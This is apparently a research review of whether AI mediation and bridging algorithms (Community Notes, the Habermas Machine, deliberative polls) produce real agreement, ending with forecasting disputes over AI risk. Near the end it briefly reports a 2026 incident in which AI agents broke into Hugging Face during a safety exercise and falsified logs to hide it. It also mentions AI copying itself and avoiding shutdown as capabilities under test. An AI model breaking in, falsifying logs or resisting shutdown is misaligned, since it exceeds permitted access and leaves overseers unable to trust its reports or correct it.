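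Twitter also ran a randomized trial on people using the service normally. Those who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Like the April survey, the trial compared notes with no notes and did not compare two ways of choosing them.

### The 2022 switch from majority rule

Bridging might also change how contributors behave, since they know that a note needs support from people unlike themselves. To look for such a change, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes.

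The same model estimated contributors' positions in both periods. The positions of both contributors and notes formed two clear peaks before the switch and less distinct ones afterwards.

The researchers also built a network linking contributors who had rated each other's notes. A link was positive if a contributor rated another's notes mostly helpful and negative if the ratings were mostly unfavourable. The researchers then measured how well the network split into two camps, with positive links inside each camp and negative links between them. This alignment score is 0 if the signs fit two camps no better than chance and 1 if they fit perfectly.

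| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment into two camps | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Share of links that were negative | 0.320 | 0.390 |

Contributors thus became more negative about each other's notes, but the negativity followed camp lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative links increased because new contributors have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual result, and spotting a flaw in a bad note takes less work than checking the sources of a good one.

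The study acknowledges that it can't show that the algorithm caused these changes. Every contributor moved to the new rule at once, so there was no control group. Twitter expanded the programme at the same time, and the number of people submitting ratings rose from 6,155 to 12,813. Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave contributors many new claims to check on a subject that may have divided Americans differently from the usual ones.

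Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis using only contributors active in both periods. These contributors' positions also became less divided, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But the same people may have rated differently because the posts had changed. The shift was gradual, which is consistent with either contributors slowly adapting to the new rule or topics slowly changing.

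The team asked independent evaluators to judge 160 notes to see whether the notes themselves had improved. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.155). The team drew the notes at random from each period, regardless of whether either algorithm would have displayed them. The test therefore measures the quality of the notes people wrote and provides little evidence about which algorithm was better at choosing among them.

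Other platforms could run a better test by introducing bridging in some randomly chosen countries before others and comparing contributors under the two rules over the same months. Meta has been piloting a system similar to Community Notes in the United States, and TikTok has announced one.

### Few notes appear, and many appear late

Most notes never reach the public. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, of which X displayed 10%. The rate was 10.85% in the data to June 2026 that Andreou and Sirivianos used. Some of the hidden notes were surely poor or unnecessary, so a low rate isn't a failure in itself. But the rule also holds back accurate notes on subjects where the two sides can't agree, and these may be the subjects where readers most need them. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13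 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that the system moderated polarizing content too little around elections.

Delay reduces the benefit of the notes that do appear. Earlier research cited by Bertani and colleagues found that a note takes an average of 26 hours to appear, while a post gets half of its reposts in about six hours. If the number of remaining reposts kept halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts would happen before the average note appeared. A few very slow notes may raise the average, so the typical delay could be shorter. Columbia Journalism Review reports that one note appeared twelve days after an account with over 130,000 followers published a misleading post about vaccines.

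X has tried to speed up Community Notes. Since July 2024, users who are not contributors have been able to request a note on a post, and experienced writers see an alert if enough people ask. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted nearly 5.9 million requests on 2.4 million posts, but only 6.3% of the posts reached the threshold of five requests. In a sample of 98,685 of these posts, all in English, they estimated that requests had prompted notes on no more than about 12%. Contributors were also less likely to write notes on requested posts about politics than on other requested posts. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method after criticism of the delays, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

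Small language communities have a further problem, because a note can't win support from both sides if too few people rate it. X published 7.76% of the notes in Greek. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the figure rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate. The shortage of raters therefore seems to explain the gap between the Greek and global rates, and changing the formula would do little to close it.

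### Notes that lose their status

X keeps updating a note's score after displaying it. In Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs' data, 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely than others to disappear, while notes on science and the economy were less likely.

The researchers examined the four hours before and after each note first appeared. Displaying a note immediately raised its number of ratings by about 39%. People whose past ratings resembled those of the note's writer then rated it more favourably on balance, while those whose ratings usually differed from the writer's rated it less favourably. Both shifts were larger for notes that later disappeared.

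When Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without the ratings from people unlike the writer, the notes that had disappeared scored much higher. They conclude that disappearance has less to do with a note's quality than with polarized or strategic rating.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A bridging algorithm requires approval from people unlike the writer, so removing their objections is bound to help contested notes. Those objections may be partisan, but they may also be right, or show that the early agreement was never very broad. X displays a note when its score crosses the threshold, and some notes cross it by chance because their first few raters were unusually favourable. Regression to the mean would bring some of those notes back below the threshold even if nobody behaved strategically.

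Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking independent fact-checkers to judge the accuracy of notes that disappeared and notes that stayed, without telling them which was which. If the two sets were equally accurate, polarized rating would be the more likely cause. Whatever the cause, the 30.2% figure indicates that agreement among a note's first raters often doesn't last once more people see it.

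### A second line of disagreement

The Community Notes algorithm places everyone along a single dimension. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues had only about 7,000 notes, and adding a second dimension barely improved their predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos tried again with 2.3 million notes and found that a second dimension clearly improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it, while a third added little.

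The first line corresponds to left and right in politics. The researchers interpret the second, which is largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. For example, two conservatives might disagree about whether to believe a government health agency. If both rate a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but a model with one line records only that two conservatives approved.

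X is much less likely to publish notes that divide raters by their trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on trust in institutions, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral.

Adding the second line to the formula would not necessarily publish more of these notes, because they had low intercepts in both versions of the model and some may be less helpful. The second line would show that people at one end of it find the notes helpful, which the current model can't distinguish from weak general appeal. X would then have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides or only one. Requiring both would probably make displayed notes even rarer, so whether a note "bridges" opposing views depends on which differences the designer has chosen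 to count.

The system also depends on honest raters. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear.

### Notes written by AI

In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets outside developers connect AI systems that write notes. People still rate the notes, and those written by AI must pass the same test as any other. Another approach, Supernotes, uses a language model to combine several human notes on the same post into one that a wider range of raters might accept, a method similar to the Habermas Machine's.

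AI writers can shorten the wait for someone to write a note, but not the wait for ratings. In Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs' data, notes had received about 80 ratings on average. If AI doubled the number of notes and people did no more rating, the average would fall to about 40, and some good notes might take longer to reach the threshold. AI-written notes could still be worth having if they went to widely shared posts that would otherwise get none.

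Developers can also use X's published ratings to learn what kind of note succeeds. This could teach a model to cite good sources and avoid sarcasm, which would help readers, but also to leave out important facts that one side dislikes. Developers can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened, so someone would need to check the notes' accuracy separately. Errors would matter because research cited in *Request a Note* suggests that people may stop believing a true claim when a language model wrongly labels it false.

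Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs suggest that language models could also help people rate notes. A model's advice might make raters more careful. But if people on both sides consulted the same model, their approval would no longer be independent, and the algorithm might count one model's judgement as agreement between opponents.

### Changing the order of a feed

Notes appear on only a small share of posts, whereas a feed's ranking algorithm affects everything a person sees there. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested whether reordering a feed changes how people feel about political opponents. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days without the company's involvement. A language model identified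 posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The researchers reduced some participants' exposure to these posts and increased others'.

People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt colder. Each difference was a little over two points on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, and the effect did not detectably differ between the parties. The effect is small for each person, but a platform could apply the same change to millions of people for years. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would then build up or fade as people got used to the new feed.

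This is strong evidence that the order of a feed can change affective polarization, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random and people were using their own accounts. It is only indirect evidence about bridging, because the language model rated posts by their text, not by whether people on both sides approved of them. A bridging algorithm might demote hostile posts too, since their targets tend to dislike them, but it would also demote a polite argument that only one side finds convincing.

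Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition designed to compare several ranking methods. Teams submitted algorithms for testing on volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. A trial of several methods with a shared control group can show whether bridging does better than simply removing hostility, which an experiment on one method can't do. To judge whether a method narrows disagreement, researchers would also need to ask participants for their views on policy.

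### Selecting content and changing minds

Like Polis, a bridging algorithm can find agreement without changing anyone's opinion. In the example of notes A and B, switching from the 84% rule to bridging would replace a note that one side liked with one that both sides found fairly helpful. A rise in cross-party approval of displayed content therefore measures what the algorithm selects, not whether people's opinions have converged.

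In Wojcik and colleagues' surveys, which randomly assigned who saw notes, the notes changed some beliefs, with no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and on Republicans. A note narrows the gap between the parties only if it has more effect on the party that was more likely to believe the claim. If 60% of one party and 30% of the other believe a false claim, and a note persuades 10% of the people in each party to stop believing it, both parties are better informed but still 30 points apart.

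Selection might also affect what people write. A contributor who learns that partisan notes never appear has a reason to use neutral language and better sources. The positions of notes were less divided after the 2022 switch, which is consistent with this, though the change in topics could also explain it. Contributors can change how they write to suit a mixed audience without changing their opinions.

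An experiment could measure all three effects on one platform. Researchers would randomly assign people to see notes chosen by majority rule, notes chosen by bridging, or no notes, and ask them about the factual claims and related policies before and after. They would also need to randomize which rule applied to contributors, because readers' answers don't show why contributors wrote the notes they did.

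## Whether measured convergence is real agreement

Agreement can mean that people endorse the same text, change a position they had stated, still hold the new position weeks later, or make a sacrifice because of it. Most of the experiments measured one or both of the first two. A few measured the third, and none has properly tested the fourth.

### Four senses of agreement

Suppose a city is considering a congestion charge, and Dev, who drives to work, is against it. A mediator writes that traffic harms people's health and that any charge should be fair to people on low incomes. Dev endorses the statement, which commits him to very little. He may also raise his rating of the charge from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale and still rate it 5 six weeks later. The hardest test of his agreement is whether he votes for a charge that would cost him £600 a year.

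Agreement in one sense is only weak evidence of agreement in another. Endorsement can be temporary, as when Community Notes lose their helpful status after more people rate them. People can also accept a cost without changing their position, so someone who loses a fair vote over a charge may pay it while still thinking it is a mistake.

The table shows what researchers measured, whatever the result.

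| Type of study | Endorsing a text | Changing position | Holding it weeks later | Accepting a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Live facilitation | No | In some studies | No | No |
| One-to-one chatbots | No | Yes | After a month, in some studies | Small sums only |
| Polis | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deliberative polls in *Beyond Polarization* | No | Yes | No | No |
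| Assemblies in Camden and Snohomish | Votes on recommendations | No | No | No |

The chatbot studies used small sums of money to measure goodwill towards opponents, which is different from willingness to bear the cost of a policy. The charity experiment used more money, but the researchers provided it, so participants didn't lose any of their own by giving way.

A modest follow-up could test the last two senses together. Six weeks after a deliberation, researchers could ask participants for their positions again, then offer each £5 to keep or give to a campaign for the policy. If the people who had switched to supporting the policy gave about as much as those who had supported it from the start, their change of position would look real.

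### What participants said about their own views

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked participants at the end of each round with the Habermas Machine whether their view had changed. Participants reported no change in 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

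If both questions cover the same rounds, then out of every 100 answers, about 60 reported no change but only 33 favoured the original opinion. So in at least 27, a participant reported no change but said that the group statement expressed their view better than their own words did. That is at least 40% of the times participants chose the group statement.

One explanation is that the machine was a better writer. Its statements were about twice as long as participants' opinions, so people could find in them a fuller version of what they already thought. Another is that the statement was broad enough to suit people who still disagreed. Some participants may also have changed their minds without noticing. The two shares add up to almost 100%, which suggests that the question did not let participants answer that neither text fitted, and this may have inflated the figure.

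Although 30.1% reported moving closer, the group agreement index rose by the equivalent of only one person in 25 changing sides. Both figures could be right, because the index ignores movement that doesn't cross the middle. Researchers could check the self-reports against each person's position ratings before and after. If people who reported no change had moved as far as those who reported moving closer, the self-reports would be poor evidence of movement.

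Tessler, Bakker and colleagues conclude that division fell at least partly because participants' perspectives converged. The self-reports support that cautious wording and also suggest that much of the enthusiasm for the group statements came from people who thought their own views had not changed.

### Rival explanations for the convergence

The control groups make chance and repeated surveys unlikely explanations for the rise in the index. Vague wording, conformity, a wish to please the researchers, anchoring and the influence of the model could all still have contributed.

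Vague wording can explain why people endorsed a statement, but it can't easily explain why their position ratings changed, because the proposition they rated stayed the same. Outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the amateur mediators', which counts against extreme vagueness. Participants also preferred statements that took account of their critiques, although revising a statement in response to a critique can improve its ratings by removing a specific claim that somebody disliked.

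Researchers could test whether a statement is vague by asking people who endorsed it what it implies. If the statement were that fewer people should go to prison, they could ask whether it supports shorter sentences for burglary or early release with electronic tags. If endorsers disagreed about these policies as much as people who had never read the statement, its wording would have hidden their disagreement.

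Conformity is harder to rule out. Participants wrote and voted in private and almost never reported unwanted pressure, and the control groups did not converge after reading other members' opinions. However, people can learn where their group stands from a group statement in a way they cannot from separate opinions, and some may want to fit in with a group they will never meet. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same text but telling half that it came from their own group and half that it came from another group discussing the same question. A larger shift among those told it came from their own group would be evidence of conformity.

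Some participants may have wanted to give the researchers the result they seemed to want. The self-reports are some evidence against this, since participants eager to please would probably have said their views had moved, and most did not. For the chatbot experiments, Walter's disguised follow-up survey a month later is stronger evidence against it, but the Habermas Machine experiments had nothing similar. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that they expected the discussion to sharpen disagreement. If those participants converged much less than the rest, a wish to please would explain part of the measured convergence.

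Anchoring is the tendency of a starting point to pull later judgements towards it. Participants critiqued one winning statement and then judged revisions of it, so they spent much of each round considering a single framing of the issue. Each round took about 15 minutes, and the final position survey came after all three rounds. If anchoring wears off quickly, positions should have shifted less on the first question than on the third. Genuine persuasion can fade too, so a better test would have some groups critique two rival statements side by side. If anchoring contributes to convergence, those groups should converge less than groups that work on one statement.

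The model may also have influenced people through how it presented the arguments, and the test for bias in the group statements was too imprecise to rule this out. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), points out that people who see a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. But he also suggests that people may be less willing to endorse an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. Researchers could attribute identical statements to a human or a machine and compare how many objections participants raise. To detect a model's own slant, they could have several models write from the same opinions and check whether people's final positions depend on which model their group had.

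These tests would need a lot of people. The analysis of the index used about 290 group discussions from the first main cohort. With that many in each of two conditions, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7.5 points, which is nearly the whole effect. Detecting whether a label accounted for half the effect, or about four points, would take roughly 1,000 discussions per condition. At three questions per group of five, that comes to about 3,400 people, more than took part in all seven evaluation experiments, so it is unsurprising that the existing data can't separate these explanations.

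### Convergence without deliberation

In *Beyond Polarization*, the control groups that only answered surveys converged, while the people who deliberated moved further apart on some questions. The data come from two online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, held in 32 countries, was about bullying, harassment and safety in virtual reality, and the 2023 poll, held in four countries, was about generative AI. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

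| | 2022, surveys only | 2022, deliberated | 2023, surveys only | 2023, deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,101 | 6,342 | 1,094 | 1,529 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 2 of 71 | 28 of 71 | 1 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Median change in variance | −6.8% | −4.0% | −5.8% | −9.3% |
| Median rank correlation (τ) | 0.296 | 0.248 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| Median movement towards the middle | 0.582 | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.564 |

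In 2022 variance typically fell less among deliberators than in the control group, who only answered the surveys, but in 2023 the deliberators converged more. The change also varied much more from question to question among deliberators, with a standard deviation of 10.1 percentage points in 2022 compared with 3.4 in the control group. Deliberation therefore seems to have brought people together on some questions and driven them apart on others.

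In the Habermas Machine experiments, the control groups' agreement index stayed flat, but their variance may still have fallen, as it did in Stanford's control groups. Comparing variance might therefore show a different effect of mediation from the one the index shows.

Goyal and colleagues measured variance across all the deliberators at once, so a rise in variance doesn't mean that discussion failed in every group. Suppose two groups each start with ratings of 3, 5 and 7. One ends at 2, 3 and 4, and the other at 6, 7 and 8. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has halved in both groups, yet the variance across all six people has risen from 3.2 to 5.6. Researchers who measure agreement only within small groups can find that it increased while the wider population became more divided.

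### Whether people reconsidered or only drifted

Goyal and colleagues see an unchanged ranking of people as consistent with conformity, and a changed one as a sign that people reconsidered. The rank correlation, τ, falls as more pairs of people switch places. It was lower among deliberators on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023.

The difference was consistent but small. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.296 means that about 65% of pairs in the 2022 control group kept their order, compared with 62% among deliberators. In 2023, the shares were 69% in the control group and 66% among deliberators. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without deliberation, and deliberation added at most about three percentage points. Some of the switching occurred because the researchers broke ties at random.

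Reshuffling doesn't prove that people thought carefully. If everyone answered the second survey at random, their order would change more than in any of these groups. The control groups account for ordinary randomness in survey answers, but deliberation could add more by leaving people torn between good arguments. Conformity can also reshuffle people if some give in to the group and others don't. A third survey a few weeks later would help, because people who had reconsidered should keep their new positions, while random changes would not last.

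Transcripts from another poll offer some evidence about why people moved. In 2021, 617 people from 38 US colleges and universities discussed voting reform, climate policy and economic policy in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 of their statements for support of the proposal, use of supporting examples or anecdotes, and novelty. Opinions moved further in favour of a proposal in groups that spoke more favourably about it. A one-point increase in average expressed support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of 1.6 points on the opinion scale. Among people who had said nothing about the proposal, the shift was 1.2 points.

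Either persuasion or conformity could produce this pattern. The link was stronger in groups that gave more examples, rising from 1.6 to about 2.1 where the average justification score was one point above the mean on a five-point scale. This favours persuasion, since someone who only wants to fit in needs reasons less. But the poll had no control group, and the briefing materials could have changed both what people said and what they came to think. An anecdote can also persuade people without being good evidence. Novel arguments made no detectable difference, which counts somewhat against the view that people change their minds mainly because they learn something new.

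### Agreeing about the disagreement

Deliberation can also be useful when nobody changes their preferred answer. The political theorist Christian List distinguishes agreement on the answer from meta-agreement, in which people agree on what the dispute is about. Suppose three people rank possible voting ages:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 17 | 18 |
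| Ben | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Chloe | 18 | 16 | 17 |

Majorities of two to one prefer 16 to 17, 17 to 18, and 18 to 16, so no age beats both of the others. Chloe's ranking is unusual in putting 17 last, perhaps because she sees 18 and 16 as natural thresholds and 17 as arbitrary. During the discussion she comes to see the question as how mature a voter should be, so she moves 17 up to second. Now 17 beats both 16 and 18 by two to one. Each person's favourite is unchanged, so a survey of preferred ages would show as much disagreement as before, but the group can now make a stable decision.

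The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting can give a clear answer even if people's views don't converge. If an odd number of voters see the options as lying along the same line, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer describe a broader version, which they call meta-consensus. Opponents can recognise each other's values as legitimate, accept that a disputed factual belief is credible, or agree on which options deserve consideration. Position ratings and the group agreement index measure none of this. The closest evidence comes from Argyle and colleagues' rewording assistant, which made people more willing to let opponents argue for their views but did not change anyone's position on guns. Dryzek and Niemeyer could count this as a success,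 although it failed to produce convergence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do but not on why. One person may want fewer people in prison to save money, another because she thinks prison makes reoffending more likely, and a third out of mercy. They can support the same law without settling their differences over justice. Sunstein regards such agreements as a way for people with deep disagreements to live together. But the agreements can be fragile, since the first person might withdraw support if prisons became cheap.

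Sunstein also applies the idea to agreement on abstract principles, where people accept the same words but disagree about what those words require in a particular case. The agreement in Taiwan that Uber regulation should be fair was of this kind.

### "Settled disagreement"

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, who created the Habermas Machine, write that people may endorse a statement because they think it is the outcome of a fair process, "reflecting a form of 'settled disagreement'", even if it does not fully match their view. They also expect different views to persist after deliberation.

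In 2026 Tessler, Evans and colleagues set out this position in more detail. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A group statement could express shared values or record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would set the agenda for a later meeting. They also discuss meta-consensus, but they use the term to mean accepting an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair. A group could do that without agreeing on what its dispute was about, and the reverse is also possible.

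This reply answers the charge that the system must force everyone into one opinion, but it makes the endorsement scores harder to interpret. Participants rated whether they personally agreed with the statement. If some of them gave high ratings because they thought the process was fair, the ratings overstate how much they agreed with its content. If they answered the question literally, the ratings give little evidence of settled disagreement.

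In a direct test, researchers would ask participants three separate questions: whether they agree with the statement, whether it describes the dispute accurately, and whether they would accept a decision based on it if their side lost. Researchers could also ask each participant to list what the group still disagrees about, then compare the lists. If the lists matched and participants' positions had not moved, that would be good evidence of a settled disagreement.

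### The critics

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine's design overemphasises how desirable agreement is. Jürgen Habermas thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement, but he described consensus as "unattainable" and accepted that a discussion might end without it. Palomo Hernández contends that the machine cannot end a discussion that way. It always returns a winning statement, so it cannot report that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. He also objects that participants never have to defend their preferences to each other, and that the designers decided which questions were too offensive to discuss.

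The objection about irreconcilable positions is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the system. Tessler, Evans and colleagues can reply that the procedure allows a statement to describe where the group disagrees. But the system selects statements for predicted endorsement, so it will report an impasse only if members are likely to rank that report above a more agreeable text. One remedy would be to include "we have found no common ground" on every ballot. If groups sometimes chose it, their endorsement of other statements would be stronger evidence of agreement.

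Other parts of the critique are less convincing. Palomo Hernández describes the machine's approach to fairness as utilitarian, but this fits the 2022 system, which averaged scores, better than the later one, which used an election instead. He also claims that the machine presents its final statement as closed to further debate, whereas Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe its statements as proposals that people can criticise, change or reject. A city council could still treat a statement as final, but that would be the council's decision rather than a feature of the machine.

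Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a design to address similar concerns. Each draft would include a line naming the value conflicts that remain. Participants could trace each clause to the contributions behind it and challenge up to three clauses per round, and members of under-represented groups could challenge more. The design would make disagreement harder to hide, but Zaghouani presents it as a blueprint for testing, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

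The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has a deeper objection to seeking consensus. She regards conflict as a permanent part of politics and argues that every consensus excludes somebody, often in a way that looks reasonable. In her view, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who fight hard but accept each other's right to fight. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite her to support the idea that a mediator could highlight legitimate differences. That partly addresses her objection, but somebody still has to decide which differences are legitimate. The facilitators in Snohomish County made such a decision when they kept data centres out of the main discussions.

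Mouffe's argument is a good reason to publish dissent alongside a group statement, but a weaker reason not to seek agreement at all, since adversaries still have to pass budgets and write laws together. Palomo Hernández, citing the political theorist Patchen Markell, suggests that Mouffe's and Habermas's traditions are less opposed than they seem, because Habermas also expected decisions to stay open to challenge.

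Sætra's main complaint is that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or feel empathy for people on the other side. The machine may therefore have produced a "linguistic compromise" that left the underlying tensions unresolved. Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. They treat it as an open question whether people need to trust each other to accept a proposal in the long term. A feeling thermometer and a survey a few months later would address both points at little cost.

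In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), published in *Science* on the same day as the Habermas Machine study, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik question how much agreement among citizens can achieve. Ball, in *Critical mass*, reports their argument that preventing democratic erosion requires as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites as to individuals. Ball adds that in another study from the same issue, interventions that reduced partisan animosity did not necessarily reduce support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Changing one attitude may therefore not change the attitudes that matter most in a crisis.

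This criticism doesn't make the measured convergence less real. Voters could sincerely come to agree on asylum policy while their representatives still gained more from continuing the dispute. Tessler, Evans and colleagues present the machine as an aid to existing institutions and leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real. They also acknowledge that the system relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and that participants who used it repeatedly might learn to manipulate the result.

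## Whether the results carry over to disputes over AI governance

Most participants in the experiments had little to lose by changing their minds. In disputes over AI governance, some of the researchers, companies and governments involved could lose money, power or security by giving way. How much AI mediation could help depends on why they disagree. They may disagree about forecasts, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or about values, such as how much risk is acceptable. Their interests may also conflict, as when each company wants the others to slow down first.

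Real disputes usually mix forecasts, values and interests. A company that profits from fast development may believe that the danger is small, or may only claim to. One way to find out what a position depends on is to ask what would change it. New evidence of danger should change the mind of someone whose position depends on a forecast, and a reliable promise from a rival should change the mind of someone who is mainly afraid of falling behind. Neither would persuade a person who thinks no company has the right to expose everyone else to even a tiny risk of extinction.

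### Forecasts of catastrophe

The best evidence on forecasts comes from two projects in which people argued about the risk at length without an AI mediator. One was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats to humanity or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

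The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

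The format may have been partly to blame. In comments under the announcement, one participant said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. An AI facilitator could plausibly have helped with both problems by summarizing long notes and pointing out where two people's assumptions differed.

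The Forecasting Research Institute's next project gave people more direct contact. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly look for evidence that could settle their dispute. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were experts concerned about the risk. They all read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

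| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But the concerned group's forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they had heard. The project had no control group, and the institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so regression to the mean could explain some of the movement.

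Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

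The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason perfectly from evidence must make the same forecast if they start with identical probabilities and know each other's current forecasts. Each must also know that the other knows this, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic. A mediator can help people share evidence and forecasts, but it can't make their starting probabilities identical.

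### Questions that could settle the dispute

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these would have answers by 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown.

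Even a good crux may narrow the gap only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate why. Each person's current forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after each of the two possible results, weighted by how likely they think each result is.

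| | Forecast now | Chance that testers find the capability | Forecast if they do | Forecast if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 20% | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 10% | 0.75% | 0.05% |
| Gap (points) | 19.9 | | 25.3 | about 14 |

If testers found the capability, the sceptic's forecast would rise sixfold, but the concerned participant's would rise by more percentage points, widening the gap between them. If testers didn't find it, the gap would narrow. So agreeing on a test doesn't guarantee convergence, although it does commit both people to taking the result seriously.

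The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were about research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A 2026 incident comes close to what the sceptics wanted to see. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This is not the same as AI systems copying themselves or avoiding shutdown, but asking the same 22 people again would show whether it changed their views.

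The groups disagreed much less about the risk over a longer period. The median concerned participant put the chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. However, the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

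A mediator like the Habermas Machine could easily write a statement that both groups would endorse, such as that AI may eventually do humanity grave harm and that society should prepare. The groups would truly agree on this, but the statement would leave out the 405-year difference that matters most for deciding whether to restrict AI development now.

### Agreement and accuracy

Forecasts, unlike political opinions, can eventually be checked against events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

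For example, experts gave a 21.4% probability to the score language models achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, while superforecasters gave it 9.3% (the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). If both groups had moved to the midpoint, about 15%, the experts would have become less accurate. A mediator for forecasters should therefore aim to make their predictions more accurate, whether or not the predictions converge.

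A mediator could also produce false agreement just by changing the format in which people give their forecasts. In a public survey cited in the discussion under the tournament announcement, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions.

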